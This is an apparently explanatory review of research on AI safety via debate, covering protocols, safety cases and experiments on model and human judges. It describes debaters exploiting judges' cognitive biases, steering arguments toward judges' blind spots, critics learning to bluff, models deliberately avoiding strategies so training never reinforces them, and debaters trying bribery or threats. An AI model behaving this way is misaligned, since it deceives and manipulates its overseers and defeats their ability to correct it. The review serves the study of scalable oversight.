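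Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to real debates. They used GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge on 100 of the easier questions from the reading test. The judge chose the right answer significantly more often when the debaters sampled their words at random and saw slightly altered versions of the judge's probabilities (p = 0.045, one-tailed). But no model learned between debates, so the experiment didn't test the regret bound.

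The guarantee also applies to play averaged over all rounds, whereas a developer would normally keep the last model. Irving and colleagues described how that model could be a bad one. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so a debater that started lying again would win for a while. They knew of no theory that showed why self-play should converge instead.

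### Betting on the weak point

A debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. He would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that quickly. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the older kind of debate, Bob has to choose a claim to attack, so he can only guess.

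*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that this claim is true. Alice earns a small reward if his estimate favours her answer. She then breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. She picks one subclaim to pursue and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the next round, she breaks that subclaim into parts, and Bob estimates those. If his new estimates imply a different probability for the subclaim, Alice wins points in proportion to the difference when she bet in the right direction, and loses points otherwise. In the last round, a person's judgement of the remaining subclaim replaces Bob's new estimate, so each debate needs one human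 judgement.

If exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither player knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true while still saying that the whole argument fails. Alice can't exploit this, because Bob has already said that whichever claim she picks is probably true.

The same tactic can defeat a sound argument. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten claims and all ten are true, a dishonest Bob can say that one of them is false without saying which. Alice can then show only that his probability for any one claim is off by ten percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten claims has ρ = 10. In the paper's example, two thirds of the published studies find that a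 drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. For that argument ρ is 4, however many studies there are. When Alice can find no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is right, but it doesn't reward false answers.

Stability determines how many debates training needs. With q subclaims in each of d rounds, if Bob guesses, he has to play about q^d debates to find the mistake once. Under the new protocol, the researchers estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. With ten subclaims and three rounds, guessing takes 1,000 debates, and the new protocol takes 64 if ρ is 4. This estimate is the closest debate theory comes to a practical number of verdicts.

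The 64 debates only begin to provide a signal. The researchers also suggest that a developer could use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training had succeeded. An honest Alice should average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 in this example. If payoffs can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.9 million debates to measure such a small average to within half its size. Payoffs that varied less would require fewer debates.

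The guarantee about truth also has demanding conditions. If training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which Bob gives his best response to Alice's strategy, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. In the same example, neither player could then gain more than about 0.00004 by changing strategy. Alice would also have to know the answers to all her own subclaims, and have stable arguments, on all but 0.004% of questions.

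Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob has a good strategy that needs only moderately more computation than Alice's. That computation still includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, so q has to be small. With ten subclaims, the factor is about a billion. The proof constructs the strategy by correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which nobody has during training, so it doesn't show that training would find that strategy. They recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, to keep him close to his best response. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

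### Errors after training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They argue that training has to reach an approximate equilibrium at which the model rarely errs, that its error rate has to stay low in use, and that the setting has to tolerate the remaining errors.

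To keep the error rate low, they would continue debate training while the agent works. Every action gets a debate, and the model is updated after every k actions. If L is the most that one bad action can cost, the total loss over T actions is, up to a constant factor, at most

L × (k√T + ε′T),

where ε′ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium. Suppose that k is 10 and ε′ is 1%. After 10,000 actions, the two terms in brackets are 1,000 and 100. After a million, both are 10,000, and from then on the second is larger. The first term is the cost of adapting to new situations, and it shrinks per action as training goes on. The second doesn't shrink per action, and it includes any mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

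This plan needs verdicts for as long as the agent is in use. People would need 1,500 hours to judge 10,000 actions at nine minutes each. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model simulates the human judges, so the human labels would go into building and checking that simulation. They expect random errors to average out during training but regard good human input as one of the hardest parts of their safety case.

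They consider the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap. A model could deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, such as an honest counterargument it doesn't want people to hear, so that training never reinforces it. The reward would then stop rising, and training would appear to have converged. Collecting more verdicts on the debates the model does produce wouldn't reveal the problem. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her to see whether her reward drops. Another is to sample many outputs from a trusted model and estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. No method yet reliably guarantees adequate exploration.

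### Predictions to test

The theory depends on five claims that experiments could check.

1. Pressure to win favours the truth. With the judge held fixed, further training should help debaters more when they defend right answers than when they defend wrong ones.
2. Rebuttals carry the benefit. Judges should decide more accurately after reading the replies than after reading only the opening statements. Irving and colleagues also suggested asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since it should stop swinging before the debate ends.
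3. Self-play settles near an equilibrium. If one player is frozen, further training of the other should gain it little, even when the experimenters push it towards strategies it has avoided.
4. Judges' errors are not systematic. Different judges should make their mistakes on different questions, and debaters should not learn to cause more of them.
5. A few queries are enough. As tasks grow longer, a judge who checks only the disputed step should remain accurate, and the amount the judge has to read should grow roughly with the logarithm of the task's length.

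## Do the experiments behave as the theory assumes?

The experiments behave only partly as the theory assumes. Training debaters to win has favoured the truth slightly in some settings, but it stopped doing so when nothing restrained the critics. Judges usually gain little from rebuttals, and many of their errors are systematic. Nobody has tested whether a judge can decide correctly by checking a single step. But few of these experiments meet the theorems' conditions, so a disappointing result doesn't refute the theorems.

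### Does pressure to win favour the truth?

In the reading test, pressure to win favoured the truth only weakly, since self-play added about 260 Elo points to the debater's rating but only four percentage points to the judge's accuracy. In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues got more accurate answers with a critic than without one, but only after they limited the length of critiques.

The theorems describe debaters who play perfectly. They mostly show that honesty is a winning strategy for such debaters, though not necessarily the only one, and they don't imply that honesty helps a debater win at every lower level of skill. An uneven trend across skill levels is therefore compatible with the theory, but developers have to train models that are still far from perfect play.

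In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can win over human judges. They built debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias in human judgment, by making them longer, adding professional-sounding jargon, using logical fallacies, or creating an early impression that would colour what followed. They rewrote the true accusation in half of these debates and the false one in the other half.

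Each of 369 people read one debate and named a suspect. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that received it. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. Rewarding a model for winning verdicts would encourage such techniques whichever answer it was defending.

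The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so an average attempt at manipulation might work less well. But nobody had optimized the speeches against people, as training would. The experiment also never gave the techniques to both sides at once, whereas in self-play both debaters would learn them and the effects might partly cancel out.

The honest side may have an advantage when the debater believes the position it defends. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were more persuasive when they defended positions they held. But their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality in side-by-side comparisons, especially for clarity and relevance. Models also tended to prefer the position that suited the judge's described personality over the one they believed. The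 advantage disappears when a model believes a wrong answer, since it can then argue for that answer as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one.

### Do rebuttals carry the benefit?

In the original theory, the truth wins because an opponent can refute a lie. In most experiments, however, judges have decided about as well without rebuttals. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals changed the share of wrong verdicts by at most 1.1 percentage points in any of five pairings. Rebuttals mainly changed the kind of mistake the weakest judge made. It accepted a wrong answer more often in full debates (14.9%, compared with 11.1% when it read only the opening speeches) and rejected a right answer less often (7.5%, compared with 11.4%).

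Elasky and Nakasako had earlier tested two-round debates on programming tasks and grid puzzles. Debate did not meaningfully improve the judges' accuracy over consultancy, and the judges did just as well when the researchers removed all the speeches.

One explanation is that the judge fails to use good refutations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve concerned logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people commonly hold false beliefs. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that supported its answer.

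The problem in the reading test was instead that honest debaters often missed the passage that would have settled the question. More skilled debaters might fix that, but they would not help a judge who cannot follow a correct objection. The theory assumes that the judge can reliably settle the small point the debate ends on. Elasky and colleagues report in a 2026 post that debate improved on the baselines only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

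The main exception is the 2026 mathematics experiment, where a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge. It may have helped only because the critic no longer had the last word.

### Does self-play settle near an equilibrium?

Kenton and colleagues saw signs that both players had stopped improving, which looks like an equilibrium. But the answers were still less accurate than those from ground-truth training, and critics kept attacking correct solutions.

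Both facts are compatible with an equilibrium, because the players compete for a particular judge's votes. If exaggerated criticism wins those votes, giving it up might not help either player. The theorems connect equilibrium to truth only by assuming that the judge decides the final point correctly. Freezing one trained player and continuing to train its opponent to win the judge's votes would be a stricter test of equilibrium than cross-play between nearby versions.

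*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) anticipated another obstacle, that a losing player may deliberately complicate the game to make the outcome more random, as people do in the board game Go. A critic facing a correct solution is in that position. It may not find a real error, but it can still raise enough doubts to win some of the judge's votes.

### Training the prover-estimator protocol

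Prover-estimator debate is the protocol designed for arguments whose flaw nobody can find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to try to train language models to play it. The models failed to learn, which Guan and Hou attribute to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn.

The experiments used questions from the reading test. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Once the players had reduced it to a subclaim simple enough to check, a larger commercial model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) took the place of the human judge. The model checked the subclaim several times, and the majority verdict counted as the judgment.

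Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each claim in a batch. After every iteration, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only once every five iterations, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The prover therefore received at most about 20 rounds of updates.

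The estimator showed no lasting improvement. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout, although it didn't reach some of the worst values seen without training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its behaviour barely changed, as the divergence between its outputs and the original model's stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have performed about as well.

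When the experiment was repeated with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the estimator's scores still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed close to zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though its input included the story.

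The prover in Guan and Hou's experiments may have hardly learned at all. This explanation fits the measurements and is simpler than theirs, which is that the players converged on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. If the rewards had favoured such strategies, the prover's reward should have risen as it discovered them, and its outputs should have moved away from those of the original model, but neither happened. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not due to the models' size, but the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no test with deliberately hidden flaws.

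The larger models also failed, which suggests that size was not the only problem, though their training was about as short as the smaller models'. The rewards may have been too noisy. The check on the last subclaim supplied labels for the subclaims above it too. Since a true detail can support a false claim, some of those labels could have been wrong even when the check was right. The players also started without examples of good play. Arnesen and colleagues successfully trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of question, but only after it had learned to imitate example debates.

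The guarantee for this protocol requires a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims and can build stable arguments. Guan and Hou's prover often could not produce relevant subclaims, so the experiment barely tested the guarantee. The failure does show that a developer can't put the protocol into a standard training procedure and expect the players to find good strategies. Guan and Hou planned to compare the protocol with direct answering and with an older form of debate, but they report no results for either and no answer accuracy on new questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a simpler method would have worked better with the same models.

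Their plan for another attempt addresses these problems one at a time. They would begin with subclaims that software can verify, and would train the estimator alone until its probabilities were reliable. The prover would then play against a frozen estimator before the two trained together. They would introduce arguments with hidden flaws only after that had worked.

More capable models would still have to meet the stability condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to build stable arguments by supporting each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence. If three sources for a subclaim are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. That rises to 10% if two of the sources copied the third.

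Asking people about individual claims can't confirm to the judge that sources are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* analyses this problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had listed as open. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about existing oversight methods in general, since none has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

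### Are judges' errors systematic?

Many of the judges' mistakes are predictable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, between 67% and 100% of judges' mistakes in full debates, depending on the pairing, came from accepting a wrong answer. Human judges make predictable mistakes too. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the human debates judged wrongly, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition that the judge already held.

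Debate can strengthen such errors in model judges. Carro and colleagues held debates within panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been instructed to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject. After the debate, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among copies given a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those given a false one, so both groups moved further towards the belief they had been given.

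In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explained how a debater could use these errors to win with a false answer. Debaters influence which questions the judge decides, so a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards questions the judge is likely to get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this argument in a 2026 paper that calls for solutions to judge hacking in recursive debate, in which debaters repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones.

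For example, suppose that a judge answers 95% of small factual questions correctly and makes all its mistakes on one kind of statistical question. If debates ended on a random question, a dishonest debater would win about 5% of the time. If the debater could steer half of its debates to those statistical questions, it would win about half of its debates, even though the judge's average accuracy had not changed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debaters argued for assigned statements, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the results measure how judges do on average, not how they would do against a debater searching for their worst errors.

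### Errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to make debate withstand a limited number of systematic human errors. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob also chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any other.

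If both players have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when her argument would still hold if the answers to any fraction ε of the questions were wrong. An argument that depends on one doubtful human judgement fails, because Bob can mark that judgement and reverse it.

It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most debates to questions in that 1%. Developers can observe which questions debates lead to, but they may not know how often each question normally comes up. Whichever questions are counted, it is still an assumption that people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of them.

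Bob's rule is also too large to write out, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. Cliff can be run on any question to check whether Bob would reject it. Each run starts from the same saved state, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. However, Cliff would have to identify in advance which human errors could matter anywhere in the argument, and Irving had no full solution for this.

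In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai objected that the rule might reject nearly everything. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 10,000. If Alice's argument needs answers to 100 of the million questions, Bob can mark all 100. Dai assumed that Bob chooses the rule after seeing the question under debate. The objection seems to apply to the procedure with Cliff, which begins with that question.

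Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The first method requires many expensive labels, and the second doesn't show that people make so few errors. No published experiment seems to have tried the protocol with people or trained models.

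### What juries can fix

Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge each debate. A jury helps when its members tend to make mistakes on different questions, but combining their votes can make the result worse when they share a bias. The table shows how often the majority would be right on a question if the jurors voted independently.

| Chance that each juror is right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 11 right |
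|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

On a question that misleads most people, a panel of eleven jurors is more likely to be wrong than a single juror. A debater who can choose where the argument ends would steer it toward such a question. Adding jurors then requires more labels and helps the dishonest side.

Model juries often share too many errors to be worth their cost. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were worth only about two independent ones, and the best single judge outperformed the panel. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r between its errors, n judges are worth

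n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges by a standard formula. Nine judges are then worth two when r is about 0.44. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible juries of three from a group of five leading small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge, and it took three times as much computation.

A jury with a mix of models and personalities may do better if its members discuss the case. Carro and colleagues studied minority judges on panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to it only 8.6% of the time. On mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the correct answer. But they changed the models and personalities together, so they can't say which mattered. They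 also didn't test mixed panels that voted without discussion.

### Are a few queries enough?

Nobody has tested this prediction directly. In nearly all the experiments the judge reads the entire transcript, and none measures how much more the judge must read as tasks get longer. Guan and Hou came closest, because their checker looked only at the last subclaim. But they kept their debates short, and the subclaims often had little to do with the original question.

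In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the most successful model judges did nearly the opposite of what the theory assumes. They usually worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. That may be practical for a short program, but it defeats the purpose of debate when a task would take a person weeks to check.

A test could use proofs of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, half of them containing one error. The critic would name one step, and the judge would see only that step and the results it depends on. If the theory describes practice well, the judge's accuracy should stay about the same as the proofs get longer. Accuracy could fall because the critic has more trouble finding the error, or because disputed steps in long proofs make less sense out of context.

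Efficient querying also makes systematic errors more dangerous, because when one human answer decides a debate, a single blind spot can reverse the result. Irving proposes that a debate approach the same conclusion through different questions, which requires more human answers. The theory gets its low query counts by assuming that the judge is right about everything they read and check.

### An ideal to approach, or a judge to exploit?

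An optimist can read these results as early attempts at the ideal debate the theory describes. Changes to the rules have already helped. Verified quotations stop debaters from inventing evidence, length limits restrain critics, and a rebuttal partly makes up for a weak judge. No trained debaters have yet used a protocol that narrows a dispute to one step under the conditions the theorems require. On this view, better judges and stricter protocols will bring practice closer to the theory.

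One reason for pessimism is that the judge stays fixed while the debaters keep learning. Every judge makes some errors, and training rewards debaters for finding them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* likewise argues that when AI systems do safety research, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warned in 2019 that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribery and threats. A bribe or threat can work even if the debater could never follow through, as long as the judge believes it.

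People who have thought for years about aligning superhuman AI disagree about how hard it is. In a debate with Irving at an alignment conference in August 2026, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that it is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

But Irving doesn't expect present experiments to settle the question. In an interview with Reed (2026), he predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, experiments with today's best models can only approach that level from below. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, therefore plans to add mathematical models and scaled-down experiments designed to reproduce the problems that arise above human level.

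The results so far fit the pessimistic account of fixed judges better, because critics learned to bluff in both of the 2026 training experiments on mathematics. But answers improved in both, so exploiting the judge doesn't always make answers worse. The optimistic account depends on whether people can correct a judge faster than debaters find its remaining errors. Testing this would require researchers to keep collecting human verdicts on the latest debates and retraining the judge on them throughout training, which no published debate experiment has done.
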